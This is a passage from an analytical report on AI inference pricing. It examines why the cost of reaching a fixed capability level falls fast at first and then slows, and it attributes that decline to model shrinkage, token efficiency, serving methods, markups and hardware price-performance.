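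List prices may also be below cost. If a company sells a new model at a loss to attract customers, the level's price falls early, and the later decline looks slow because part of it has already happened. When the company ends the subsidy, the price can stay flat or rise even as the cost of serving the model keeps falling. If the subsidy had halved the price, ending it would hide a year of cost declines at 2x a year. Subsidies therefore plausibly exaggerate the slowdown, but the size of the error is unknown because no public data show how large they are or how they vary with a level's age.

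## What makes prices fall quickly at first, and which causes can run out?

Measurement errors probably explain only part of why prices fall faster for new capability levels than for old ones, so the rest must come from real changes. These could be cheaper chips, smaller models, shorter answers, more efficient serving and lower markups. Several of these can lower the price only up to a point.

### The price of a task as a product

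The price of a task is the product of four factors divided by a fifth:

price = h × c × n × m / e.

The last column gives invented but plausible values.

| Symbol | Factor | Example |
|---|---|---|
| h | Hardware cost per operation at the chip's rated speed | $2 an hour for 10¹⁵ operations a second |
| c | Operations per token | 40 billion |
| n | Tokens per task | 5,000 |
| m | Markup | 2 |
| e | Serving efficiency, the useful work done relative to the rated speed | 20% |

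A model performs about two operations per active parameter for each token, because it multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running total. The 40 billion operations therefore imply 20 billion active parameters. With these values, the task costs about 0.11 cents. The formula is simplified because it treats input and output tokens alike.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

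ln(price) = ln(h) + ln(c) + ln(n) + ln(m) − ln(e).

The log rate at which the price falls is the sum of the rates at which h, c, n and m fall, plus the rate at which e rises.

A factor with a floor can lower the price by only a limited amount. If competition drives the markup from 4 down to 1, it contributes ln(4) ≈ 1.39 to the total log decline in price. If that happens within a year, it accounts for more than half of a 13x annual decline (a log rate of 2.54), then contributes nothing further. Better chips, by contrast, lower the cost of serving old and new levels alike, so hardware adds about the same amount to the rate at every age.

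### Separating hardware and markup from the rest

Gundlach and colleagues estimated how much of the price fall remains after removing the effects of hardware and markup. They took scores and token counts from Epoch AI's benchmark records, and prices from archived Artificial Analysis pages from April 2024 to November 2025, which listed the cheapest provider of each model. They multiplied token counts by prices to get the cost of running a whole benchmark. Their largest sample, for GPQA Diamond, has 138 prices for 93 models. They also used SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairs to real software for which they had only 21 prices, and a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition.

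The main regression leaves out any model that an earlier one beat on both score and price. For a model with score s (as a fraction) and benchmark cost C at time t,

ln(C) = β₀ + β₁ ln(s / (1 − s)) + β₂t + error.

The coefficient β₂ is the yearly change in log cost at a constant score, so cost falls by a factor of exp(−β₂) each year. The table gives the estimates with their 90% intervals.

| Benchmark | All models | Open-weight models | Open-weight models, hardware removed |
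|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3x (2.4x to 11.5x) | 4.6x (2.2x to 9.6x) | 3.2x (1.5x to 6.8x) |
| Mock AIME | 11.7x (5.3x to 25.9x) | 4.7x (1.9x to 11.3x) | 3.3x (1.4x to 7.9x) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7x (0.7x to 32x) | Too few models | Too few models |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise the overall fall as 5x to 10x a year. The open-weight column is meant to exclude changes in markup. *Observations about LLM inference pricing* uses the same reasoning to estimate costs. With many sellers, the lowest price should approach the cost of serving one more request, provided the cheapest hosts aren't losing money.

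To remove the effect of hardware improvements, Gundlach and colleagues divided by 1.43x a year, which leaves roughly 3x a year for algorithms. The 1.43x figure is equivalent to a 30% yearly fall in cost, which is how they describe their hardware source, an Epoch AI estimate. But the title of that estimate describes a 30% yearly rise in performance per dollar, or 1.3x, which would leave about 3.5x a year for algorithms.

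On GPQA Diamond, algorithms account for 70% of the fall in price on a log scale, hardware for 21%, and the gap between all models and open-weight models for 9%. On mock AIME, algorithms account for 48% and that gap for 37%. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the gap to competition, but its size is very uncertain because the intervals overlap so much.

The estimate for algorithms also depends on which models are included. Among all open-weight models, including those that set no record, the cost of a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2x a year, less than hardware improvements alone should have produced. Gundlach and colleagues say that many developers aim for other qualities, such as speed. The record-setting models are the relevant ones for measuring the lowest price of a capability level.

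Gundlach and colleagues compare their result with an experimental finding that energy efficiency, excluding hardware gains, improved 3.1-fold between 2023 and 2025. If that gain took two years, it is only about 1.8x a year, so the two results agree less closely than they appear to. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the 3.2x estimate half the weight in a pool of four measures of efficiency progress, but notes that it is much lower than other measures.

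"Algorithms" in this calculation covers everything except hardware and markup, including smaller models, fewer tokens and better serving. We can't tell from a yearly average of 3x whether the gains from any of these slow as a level ages. One hint is that the cost of the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores fell 31x a year, while that of the lowest band fell 1.7x. In the group's earlier forum post, *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference*, open-weight prices fell at similar rates at all levels of quality, but in the newer paper, open-weight prices also fell faster at higher scores. The newer result weakens the case that markups alone explain why harder levels get cheaper faster.

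### Smaller models

In *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024), Xiao, Cai and colleagues measured how quickly developers fit the same capability into fewer parameters. They trained six small reference models of 5 million to 800 million parameters and used them to estimate how scores rise with size. They could then calculate any other model's effective size, which is how large a reference model would have to be to match it. Capability density is effective size divided by actual size. A 3-billion-parameter model that performs like a 9-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

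They applied the measure to 29 open-weight models and five benchmarks, including MMLU. Llama 1, released in February 2023, had a density below 0.1, while Gemma 2 9B and MiniCPM-3-4B reached about 3 in 2024. The highest density doubled about every 3.3 months, growing 12x a year. A later version of the study covers 51 models and extends the data to April 2025, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. In that version, density doubled every 3.5 months, growing 11x a year, so the pace had hardly changed.

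The trend follows the densest model at each date, whatever its score, so newer and more capable models can keep this steady growth going even if the size needed for an old level stops shrinking. Llama 3.2 3B scored 64% on MMLU in September 2024. If the size needed for that score had halved every 3.5 months, a model with about 17 million parameters would have been enough by November 2026. But the cheapest known model at GPT-3 level in 2026 was still Llama 3.2 3B.

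Xiao and colleagues attribute most of the increase in density to more and better training data. Llama 1 was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Appenzeller also cites longer training as a major reason a model with 1 billion parameters could beat one with 175 billion from three years earlier.

Longer training has diminishing returns. Xiao and colleagues model the loss L, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the correct answers to benchmark questions, as

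L = aN^(−α) + bD^(−β),

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. Developers can keep the loss the same while shrinking N if they increase D enough to offset the change. The next table uses invented values, with α = β = 0.3 and the two terms equal at the start.

| Training data | Size needed for the same loss | Further shrinkage |
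|---|---|---|
| Original amount | 100% | |
| 10 times as much | 26% | 3.9x |
| 100 times as much | 16% | 1.7x |
| 1,000 times as much | 12% | 1.3x |
| Unlimited | 10% | |

The first tenfold increase in data allows the model to be almost four times smaller, while the third cuts the remaining size by only about a fifth. Better data or training methods can change the constants and allow the model to shrink further. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how much this has happened. It uses about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the highest scores attainable with a given amount of training computation. On four of six tasks, the limits fitted to earlier models also fitted later ones closely, but on mathematics the attainable score kept rising.

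This suggests that on many tasks developers have shrunk models largely by training them for longer, the method with diminishing returns. Mathematics may have more room left, which would fit Roodman's finding that prices fell faster for mathematics than for games.

Distillation can speed up the early fall in price because developers can start using it once a larger model has reached the new level and can serve as the teacher. The first successful student may be much smaller than its teacher, which leaves less cost for later students to cut.

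But the evidence on distillation is mixed. Xiao and colleagues compared several distilled or pruned models (pruning removes parameters from a trained model) with the larger models they came from. Only Gemma 2 9B had a higher density than its parent. The others, including Llama 3.2 3B, lost proportionally more capability than size, possibly because their developers didn't train them enough. Such a model can still lower the price of an old capability level, as Llama 3.2 3B did.

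Epoch AI warns that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so part of the measured shrinkage may not carry over to other work.

### Facts take up space

Factual knowledge is harder to compress than reasoning. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested this with 1,400 questions about facts of varying obscurity, such as the year a university was founded. A model can't work out such answers, so it must have stored them. If the density trend applied to facts, accuracy at a given model size would have risen by 0.0129 a month, on a scale from 0 to 1. Across 100 open-weight models, it rose by only 0.0013, with an interval that includes zero.

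Benjamin and Lawrence reproduced an earlier version of the work and found serious faults. About 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers, and correcting the scoring greatly changed Li's estimates of the sizes of proprietary models. But every check they made still showed no improvement in factual recall. They reject Li's claim to have disproved the density trend, because Xiao and colleagues hadn't designed it to cover factual recall. They note that models of a given size had improved on MMLU and HumanEval over the same period, often dramatically.

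The density trend has therefore not held for obscure facts, and the fit for general benchmarks extends only to April 2025. Most benchmarks require both knowledge and reasoning. If a capability level depends heavily on knowledge, the models that reach it should stop getting smaller sooner.

Some models partly avoid this limit with a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token uses only some of the parameters. Li found that factual recall is more closely related to the total number of parameters than to the number used per token, so a provider can keep knowledge in parameters that most tokens don't use and save computation without losing facts. The unused parameters still take up memory, which also costs money.

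Mixture-of-experts designs may help least at old capability levels. Gundlach and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts models were often the most cost-efficient open-weight models at moderate and high cost, while models that use all their parameters for every token remained cheaper at the lowest accuracy. They suggest that each expert may need a minimum size to be useful.

Presumably no model below a certain size can reach a given score, but nobody knows that size. Epoch AI expects such a minimum for general agentic ability (carrying out long tasks independently), however developers distil the model. The loss formula implies a minimum only for fixed data and methods. The number of facts a score requires also limits how small a model can be, since experiments have found that models store about 2 to 4 bits of knowledge per parameter. If a score required 100 million facts of 9 bits each,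 the model would need at least 225 million to 450 million parameters. But no one has counted the facts needed for GPT-3's or GPT-4's score on MMLU. The minimum could be just below the size of the smallest models on sale today, or many times smaller.

### Fewer tokens and cheaper tokens

Reasoning models can also save money by learning to reach an answer with less text. In Epoch AI's FrontierMath comparison, GPT-5.2 at low effort matched o4-mini's score of roughly 27% with about 5 million output tokens instead of 43 million. The table splits the fall in cost into its two parts.

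| Factor | Change over eight months | Contribution to the log fall |
|---|---|---|
| Number of output tokens | 8.6 times fewer | 2.15 |
| Price per output token | About 2.9 times higher | −1.05 |
| Cost | About 3 times lower | 1.10 |

The higher token price offset about half of the saving. The two may be linked, because a larger model can sometimes solve in a few steps a problem that takes a smaller model many. Epoch AI notes that models are getting better at doing tasks without writing out their reasoning, but that this may require larger models. Shrinking a model can therefore make it harder to shorten its reasoning, so adding the best rate for each would overstate how far prices could fall.

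The number of tokens also has a minimum, because a model has to read the question and write an answer even if it writes no reasoning. Models without extended reasoning were already close to this minimum when they answered MMLU's multiple-choice questions. The first models to reach high scores on GPQA Diamond or FrontierMath used far more tokens than the minimum.

This difference could account for part of the gap that Roodman found. Most of the two-year-old levels in the data date from before reasoning models, so there were never many reasoning tokens to cut. Their prices would have fallen more slowly than those of today's new levels even when they were new.

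OpenAI's GPT-6 models are a more recent example. Astra is the most capable version and Sol is the mid-priced one. On 9 September, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported that Astra had matched Fable 5.1 on the Intelligence Index at about 40% of the cost per task. Three weeks later, GPT-6.1 Sol came within one point of Astra at less than a quarter of Astra's cost, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that by 17 November, GPT-6.2 Sol had matched GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost.

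| Model | Date of report | Cost per task | Token price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 9 September 2026 | $3.26 | $20 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, one point lower | 29 September 2026 | $0.72 | $4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 17 November 2026 | About $0.49 | $4 |

The last cost is 15% of Astra's $3.26, assuming that Astra's cost per task had not changed since September. On that assumption, the cost of this level fell 6.7-fold in ten weeks. On a log scale, this ten-week fall is three-quarters of an average level's fall in a year, and the fivefold difference in token price accounts for about 85% of the ten-week fall.

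The rest came from changes in the number or type of tokens. Between GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol, the cost per task fell by about a third while the input and output prices stayed the same. The newer model must have used fewer tokens or had more of its input cached. Cached input costs less because the provider has already processed and stored it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* lists cached input at $0.10 per million tokens for Sol and $1 for GPT-6 Astra.

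Savings from caching can outweigh the cost of longer answers. GPT-6.1 Sol wrote 10% to 30% more output tokens than GPT-6 Sol, yet it cost 31% less per task. The input and output prices were the same, but OpenAI had halved the price of cached input. Cached text can make up much of an AI agent's bill because the agent rereads its instructions and earlier work at every step. The usual token price averages only the input and output prices, so it doesn't reflect this saving.

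OpenAI publishes neither the sizes of these models nor the cost of serving them. The fivefold difference in token price could reflect a smaller model, a smaller markup or both.

### More work from the same chip

Providers can also serve the same model more efficiently. The largest gain comes from batching, or handling many customers' requests at once. To produce one token, a chip has to read the model's active parameters from memory. If this takes 10 milliseconds, a chip serving one customer produces 100 tokens a second. With 50 customers, it can use each read for all of them and produce 5,000 tokens a second at nearly the same cost.

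Batching stops helping when arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. If the chip can do the arithmetic for 100 tokens in those 10 milliseconds, a batch of 200 takes twice as long, so the time per token stays the same. Memory also limits batch size, because the chip has to store information about each customer's text. Epoch AI lists several techniques that relax these limits, such as compressing the stored information or having a small model draft tokens for the large one to check. Serving efficiency can keep rising as engineers invent more of these techniques, but none can make a chip run faster than its physical maximum.

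Lower-precision arithmetic has a clearer limit. Appenzeller estimated that moving from 16 bits per number to 4 would raise performance at least fourfold. Only two more halvings are possible after that, to 2 bits and then 1. The need to store facts may prevent even those, because a 4-bit parameter can hold at most 4 bits of information, already close to the 2 to 4 bits of knowledge per parameter that models have been found to store.

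The fall in the price of GPT-3.5-level capability gives a rough idea of how much serving, hardware and markup contributed beyond model shrinkage. Xiao and colleagues report a 267-fold fall between December 2022 and August 2024, from $20 to $0.075. The $0.075 is too low because it covers only input tokens for Gemini 1.5 Flash. With the average price of $0.13 in Epoch AI's data, the fall is about 150-fold, or 20x a year. Dividing that yearly rate by the 12x yearly growth in density leaves about 1.7x a year for everything else. The split is rough because density growth doesn't measure shrinkage at a fixed level of capability.

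Better chips and most improvements in serving apply to old and new models alike, so they don't explain a slowdown with age. Batching may be an exception. A host can fill large batches when many customers use a model, but demand for an old model may dwindle until the batches are too small to be efficient.

### Competition and the early premium

Roodman and Bye attribute part of the fast early fall to the loss of the premium that companies can charge before rivals reach the same level. The premium can disappear only once, and a provider can't charge less than its costs for long, so this cause can lower prices only so far.

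The long price series only partly fit the idea that a premium lasts until rivals arrive. The price of GPT-4 level performance fell by about 4x a year while only OpenAI's models set it, and much faster after Google entered in May 2024, which is consistent with such a premium. But OpenAI cut the price of GPT-3 level performance 30-fold between November 2021 and March 2023, before any rival appears in that series.

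OpenAI's recent prices are consistent with a premium too. GPT-6 Astra launched at 2.5 times the token price of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Ten weeks later, GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, cost 20% less and scored five points higher. But the higher launch price could also reflect a larger model, and the later cut could reflect cheaper serving.

In its March 2025 analysis, Epoch AI found no clear evidence of falling margins. This is only weak evidence against an early premium, because providers rarely disclose what it costs them to serve a model. In *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, published at the end of that year, Epoch AI took the same price falls as a sign of both more competition and large efficiency gains.

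The size of the slowdown is a stronger objection. Markups alone could explain the gap Roodman found between new and two-year-old levels only if companies launched at six to eight times the price that competition later allows.

Gundlach and colleagues' estimates suggest a smaller effect. Prices for all models fell faster than open-weight prices by a factor of about 1.2 a year on GPQA Diamond and 2.5 on mock AIME. On a log scale, these factors would explain less than a tenth of the slowdown on GPQA Diamond and up to half on mock AIME. The estimates average over levels of all ages, so the effect in a level's first year could be larger. The price of scoring between 40% and 60% on GPQA Diamond also dropped suddenly across all models but not among open-weight models, which is consistent with a collapsing premium. Falling markups are therefore a plausible part of the early decline, but technical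 progress probably accounts for more of it.

### A two-stage example

The invented figures below show how these causes could combine. In the first year, distillation and longer training make the model much smaller, developers cut unnecessary reasoning, and competitors halve the markup. By the third year, most of these savings have already been made.

| Factor | Year one | Log rate | Year three | Log rate |
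|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation per token | 5x | 1.61 | 1.5x | 0.41 |
| Tokens per task and serving efficiency | 3x | 1.10 | 1.2x | 0.18 |
| Markup | 2x | 0.69 | 1x | 0 |
| Hardware | 1.4x | 0.34 | 1.4x | 0.34 |
| Price | 42x | 3.74 | 2.5x | 0.92 |

In the first year, smaller models cut the price 5x, fewer tokens and better serving 3x, lower markup 2x, and better chips 1.4x, for a total of 5 × 3 × 2 × 1.4 = 42x. In the third year, the total is only 1.5 × 1.2 × 1 × 1.4 ≈ 2.5x. Chips improve at the same pace throughout, and only the markup has stopped falling altogether. Measured in logs, smaller models account for 43% of the slowdown, tokens and serving for 33%, and markup for 25%. Hardware's share of the price fall rises from 9% in the first year to 36% in the third, so most of the third-year decline still comes from smaller models, fewer tokens and better serving.

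## Do old levels settle at the pace of hardware improvement?

If the claim about the end point is right, an old level eventually gets cheaper only as fast as hardware price-performance improves. For computation, price-performance has improved by an average of about 1.5x a year since 2023. The prices of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 level performance have fallen 1.7x to 1.8x a year since October 2024. That is close to the hardware rate, but two years of prices are too few to show that the decline has settled there.

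### Computation per dollar

Epoch AI estimated how much computing power buyers got per dollar spent on AI chips in each quarter from 2023 to 2025, using data on 24 chips and giving more weight to those that sold more. Computing power per dollar rose 49% a year after inflation, or 1.49x, with a 90% interval from 1.36x to 1.66x. This is close to the 1.43x that Gundlach and colleagues used to separate hardware from algorithms. The rate was similar over a longer period. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but is roughly 200 times as powerful. That makes it about 37 times better per dollar, or 1.5x a year over nine years.

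Hardware improvement comes in bursts. Computation per dollar grew only 6% a year from early 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300. Chips bought in 2025 offered 91% more computation per dollar than those bought in 2024.

These figures are based on purchase prices and the peak speeds on the chips' specification sheets. A company that serves models rents chips or spreads their purchase price over several years, and it keeps older chips in use, so its costs may lag behind the trend.

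### Why memory bandwidth matters

A chip generating text often runs below its peak speed because reading from memory can take longer than the arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through an example in which a rack of 72 GB200 chips serves Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. Each customer sends 8,000 tokens and receives 1,000.

The chips process all the input tokens together, so this stage depends on computing speed. They write the output one token at a time, which depends mainly on memory bandwidth. The parameters take up 500 gigabytes and the rack can read 576 terabytes a second, so each pass through the model takes at least 0.87 milliseconds, however many customers share it. With B customers, answering one request from each requires about 869 + 0.5B milliseconds of memory reading and 1.5B milliseconds of computation. The two can overlap,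 so the longer one determines the total time.

| Customers in the batch | Memory time | Computing time | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 919 ms | 150 ms | 109,000 |
| 400 | 1,069 ms | 600 ms | 374,000 |
| 869 | 1,304 ms | 1,304 ms | 667,000 |
| 2,000 | 1,869 ms | 3,000 ms | 667,000 |

With 100 customers, doubling the bandwidth would double the output, while faster computation would add nothing. Above 869 customers, the reverse is true. Real systems run slower than this calculation suggests. Epoch AI adjusted it to match test results, allowed for a small model that drafts tokens for the large one to check, and arrived at about 400,000 tokens a second.

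Large batches also make each customer wait longer. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports tests of Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newer generation. Increasing the number of simultaneous requests from five to 1,536 raised total output 61-fold, from 804 to 48,929 tokens a second, but cut each customer's speed from 161 to 32. A provider that promises fast replies has to keep its batches small, so its costs depend more on bandwidth.

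### Bandwidth per dollar

Based on Epoch AI's prices and chip specifications, bandwidth per dollar improved by roughly 1.25x a year between an H100 bought in early 2023 and a GB300 bought in late 2025, while computation per dollar improved by almost 1.5x a year. The GB300 has 2.4 times the bandwidth of the H100 (8 terabytes a second, up from 3.35) and cost about 1.3 times as much after inflation. It has the same bandwidth as the GB200 but its price is about 13% higher, so bandwidth per dollar fell by about 12% between those two chips.

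Other figures give a different answer. Epoch AI estimates that the world's total bandwidth grows 4.1x a year and its total computing capacity 3.4x. If the same purchases account for both, bandwidth per dollar must have improved faster than computation per dollar, at perhaps 1.8x a year. The mix of chips may explain part of the disagreement. Epoch AI's price study treats Nvidia's H100 and H200 as one product, although the H200 has more bandwidth at the same computing speed.

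The longer record points to a slower rate. A Stanford course page, crediting Epoch AI, says memory bandwidth grows 28% a year. If that is growth per chip, and prices rose as they did between the P100 and the GB300, bandwidth per dollar improved by only about 6% a year. High-bandwidth memory also rose from 52% of the component cost of AI chips in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, according to Epoch AI. The hardware rate for bandwidth is therefore much less certain than the rate for computation, and could be well below it.

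### Capacity for agents and capacity for small models

Neither rate measures how much useful work a chip does. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Jason Li, November 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which also accounts for memory and the links between chips. According to Nexithon Technologies, the index rates a GB300 at about 25 times the capacity of an H100 for work by AI agents, although the GB300's 8-bit computing speed is only 2.5 times as high. Much of the difference comes from how the chips are connected. GB300s in groups of 72 have about 1.9 times the capacity per chip of B300s, which use the same silicon but are in groups of eight. NVIDIA publishes a larger gap from another test, in which a GB300 supported 57.5 agents at once and an H200 supported 1.4.

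A 25-fold gain for about 1.3 times the price is 19 times the capacity per dollar, or nearly 3x a year between early 2023 and late 2025. At that rate, hardware alone would account for most of the 4.7x annual fall in the price of two-year-old levels.

But the index probably overstates the gain for old levels. Agents reread long texts at every step, and many of them run on models too large for one chip. A 3-billion-parameter model fits easily on one chip, and a short multiple-choice question gives it little text to store. Amazon's guidance to its cloud customers, quoted by Nexithon Technologies, compares chips with the L4, a modest chip suited to small models. An H200 delivers 3.8 times the L4's output at 3.5 times the cost, a gain of only 9% per dollar. The cheaper L40S does better, with about 2.5 times the output at 1.7 times the cost.

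Newer hardware may therefore lower the cost of new levels faster than the cost of old ones. If so, hardware contributes to the slowdown with age instead of adding the same amount to the rate of decline at every age. The hardware rate that an old level should settle at would then probably be closer to the chip specifications' 1.25x to 1.5x a year than to the index's 3x a year.

Total capacity can grow without tokens getting cheaper, since companies can buy more chips. Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that capacity for agents grew 4.6x while computing capacity grew 2.6x. The 4.6x happens to be close to the 4.7x for two-year-old levels, but it counts all the chips that companies have. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the growth in computing power sold at 2.5x a year. Computation per dollar grew 1.49x, so the other 1.7x came from higher spending.

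### Have the oldest levels reached the hardware rate?

The table compares the slowest price declines at old levels with hardware improving at 1.49x a year, a log rate of 0.40.

| Price series | Annual factor | Log rate | Share that hardware would explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year-old levels on five benchmarks | 4.7x | 1.55 | 26% |
| GPT-3 level, December 2023 to October 2024 | 3.5x | 1.25 | 32% |
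| GPT-3.5 level since October 2024, if Ling-2.6-flash reaches it | 2.4x | 0.88 | 46% |
| GPT-3 level since October 2024 | 1.8x | 0.59 | 68% |
| GPT-3.5 level since October 2024 | 1.7x | 0.53 | 75% |

The first two rates are far above the hardware rate. For GPT-3 level, the 32% is too high, because computation per dollar hardly improved until the middle of 2024. If hardware improved by 6% a year, it would explain only about 5% of the decline in price at that level.

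Only the last two rows show prices falling at close to the rate of hardware improvement. They also fit the proposed cause, since no newer, smaller model contributed to these declines, which leaves hardware, serving efficiency and markup as possible causes. The prices fell somewhat faster than the three-year average hardware improvement of 1.49x, but slightly slower than the 1.91x improvement between chips bought in 2024 and those bought in 2025.

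A longer series would settle the question. Suppose each recorded price is typically about 30% above or below its underlying trend, because prices move in steps and hosts charge different amounts. A log rate calculated from two prices T years apart then has a standard error of about 0.3 × √2 / T ≈ 0.42/T. For the gap between two rates to be at least twice this standard error, T must be at least 0.85 divided by the gap.

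| True rate of price decline | Gap from 1.49x in logs | Years needed to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| 4.7x | 1.15 | 0.7 |
| 2.4x | 0.48 | 1.8 |
| 1.8x | 0.19 | 4.5 |
| 1.7x | 0.13 | 6.4 |

Two years are enough to distinguish a price decline of 2.4x a year from the hardware rate, but not a decline of 1.7x or 1.8x. If hardware improves at 1.66x a year, the top of Epoch AI's interval, it would take more than ten years to distinguish that rate from a 1.8x decline.

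The timing of price cuts could give an earlier answer. Hardware improves in bursts, so if the price of an old level depends on hardware, it should stay flat for a while and then fall as hosts install a new generation of chips. Tracking the prices of the same small models through two or three generations would show whether this happens. If prices fall steadily between generations, something other than hardware must be lowering them.

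### What it costs to serve a small model

If a chip rents for $2 an hour and processes 10,000 tokens a second with a small model, it processes 36 million tokens an hour, so a million tokens cost $2/36 ≈ $0.056. DeepInfra sells a million tokens from Llama 3.2 3B for $0.02, about a third of that. To break even at that price with the same rent, a host would have to process 100 million tokens an hour, or about 27,800 a second.

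This is feasible. A model with 3 billion parameters needs about 6 billion operations per token, so a chip rated at 10¹⁵ operations a second could in principle process about 167,000 tokens a second. The average token price also counts three input tokens for every output token, and chips can process input tokens in parallel.

| Tokens per second | Share of rated speed | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
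| 10,000 | 6% | $0.056 |
| 27,800 | 17% | $0.020 |
| 108,000 | 65% | $0.005 |
| 167,000 | 100% | $0.003 |

Epoch AI's rack calculation matched real tests best with chips running at 65% of their rated computing speed. If a host could reach that with a small model, its cost would be about half a cent, a quarter of the list price. Nobody outside DeepInfra knows how close it comes to this. At 17%, it would make no profit but could save money by serving more efficiently. At 65%, it would be charging four times its cost, and competitors could undercut it. Either way, with the same chip, rent and model, more efficient serving and lower markups together can cut this price by a factor of only about four.

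A fourfold cut spread over five years would lower the price by 1.3x a year. With hardware also improving 1.49x a year, the price would fall almost 2x a year for those five years, then slow to the hardware rate. A smaller model that still reaches the level would extend the period of faster decline.

Better software can quickly exhaust the savings available on a given chip. Hart (2026), in *Nvidia Blackwell Cuts AI Inference Costs 35x Per Token*, reports that it cut the cost of serving OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on Blackwell chips from $0.11 to $0.02 per million tokens within two months of launch. DeepInfra's average price for that model is $0.074, so there may still be room for price cuts, although published costs usually assume large, full batches. The fivefold saving came while the software for the chips was new, and hosts can't keep making savings that large on the same chips for long.

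List prices can also fall below the cost of serving a model. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* lists two models at $0.00. Someone other than the user is paying for the chips that serve them, so these prices are not evidence of how fast hardware is improving.

### When chips are scarce

The cost of a token is the chip's hourly rent divided by the number of tokens it processes in an hour, and the rent can rise. If rent doubled from $2 to $4 an hour, a host that just breaks even charging two cents would need to charge four. Even if its chips processed 1.49 times as many tokens as the year before, its cost would rise by a third, to 2.7 cents. The host would have to raise its price or stop selling the model, and the old level would get more expensive.

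There are signs that computing capacity is scarce. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing by roughly 10x a year and the capacity to supply them by 3.4x. It expected this to raise the price of tokens from large models and push everyday users towards smaller ones. The demand figure is uncertain because nobody knows how large the models producing those tokens are. In November, Epoch AI's *AI chips* still described demand as outstripping supply. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reports that the chipmaker TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026 while its customers asked for more. Ordinary computer memory is also scarce, and Alderson records the price of one type rising from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025.

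In his newsletter, Clark summarises an argument by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that computing power might become ten or more times as expensive. Patel argues that as AI systems take over more valuable work, the companies using them for it will outbid everyone else for chips. A tenfold rise in chip rents would cancel almost six years of hardware improvement at 1.49x a year.

This may affect small models less. If a GB300 does 25 times as much agent work as an H100, companies that run agents have less reason to bid for old H100s, which still serve small models well. But in a severe shortage, those companies might rent whatever is available.

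Alderson expects supply to improve in 2028, when new chip factories begin large-scale production. Rents could then drop while chips keep improving, so the price of an old level would fall faster than hardware price-performance for a time. A price series that starts or ends during a shortage can therefore give a misleading rate, even if hardware improvement is the only thing still making the level cheaper.

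## How should recent rates be extrapolated?

Extrapolating the average price fall of 13x a year over the next three years gives a total fall of about 2,200x. This probably overstates the fall by a factor of three for a capability level that a model has only just reached, and could overstate it by a factor of 200 for a level that is already two years old.

### A curve through the two published rates

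A forecast needs a rate for every age, and Roodman and Bye published only two, equivalent to log rates of 1.08 a quarter for new levels and 0.39 for two-year-old ones. One of the paths used earlier to connect them, in which the log rate shrinks by about 12% every quarter, can be written as

r(a) = 1.08 × e^(−0.129a),

where a is the level's age in quarters. Adding up the log rates from age 0 to age A gives the total fall:

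ln(total fall) = 8.39 × (1 − e^(−0.129A)).

The 8.39 is the starting rate divided by the rate at which it shrinks, before rounding. After eight quarters the formula gives 8.39 × 0.642 ≈ 5.39, and e^5.39 is about 220.

| Year of the level's life | Fall in that year | Total fall on the curve | Total fall at a constant 13x |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 29x | 29x | 13x |
| Second | 7.5x | 220x | 170x |
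| Third | 3.3x | 730x | 2,200x |
| Fourth | 2.1x | 1,500x | 29,000x |
| Fifth | 1.5x | 2,300x | 370,000x |

The curve and the constant rate give similar total price declines for a little over two years, then diverge quickly. At about age five, the curve's rate of decline drops below 1.4x a year, an illustrative hardware rate within the 1.25x to 1.5x range that chip specifications suggest. A forecaster who uses the curve should switch to the hardware rate at that age. If the curve continued unchanged, no level would ever get more than about 4,400 times cheaper, which makes little sense while chips keep improving.

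Two points aren't enough to show that this curve is right, since many others pass through both. The next table compares some of them over three years. The hyperbola is r = 1.08 / (1 + 0.225a), which drops quickly at first and then slowly levels out.

| Assumption | New level | Two-year-old level |
|---|---|---|
| Log rate drops by equal amounts until it reaches zero | 820x | 2.4x |
| Log rate shrinks by equal proportions (the curve above) | 730x | 11x |
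| Log rate shrinks towards a floor of 1.4x a year | 710x | 15x |
| Hyperbola | 530x | 26x |
| Constant 4.7x a year | 104x | 104x |
| Hardware only, 1.4x a year | 2.7x | 2.7x |

For a new level, the choice of curve matters little, because most of the fall happens between the two ages for which there are data. But for a two-year-old level, the whole forecast lies beyond the data, so the four curves give falls ranging from 2.4x to 26x. Assuming that the decline has stopped slowing gives 104x.

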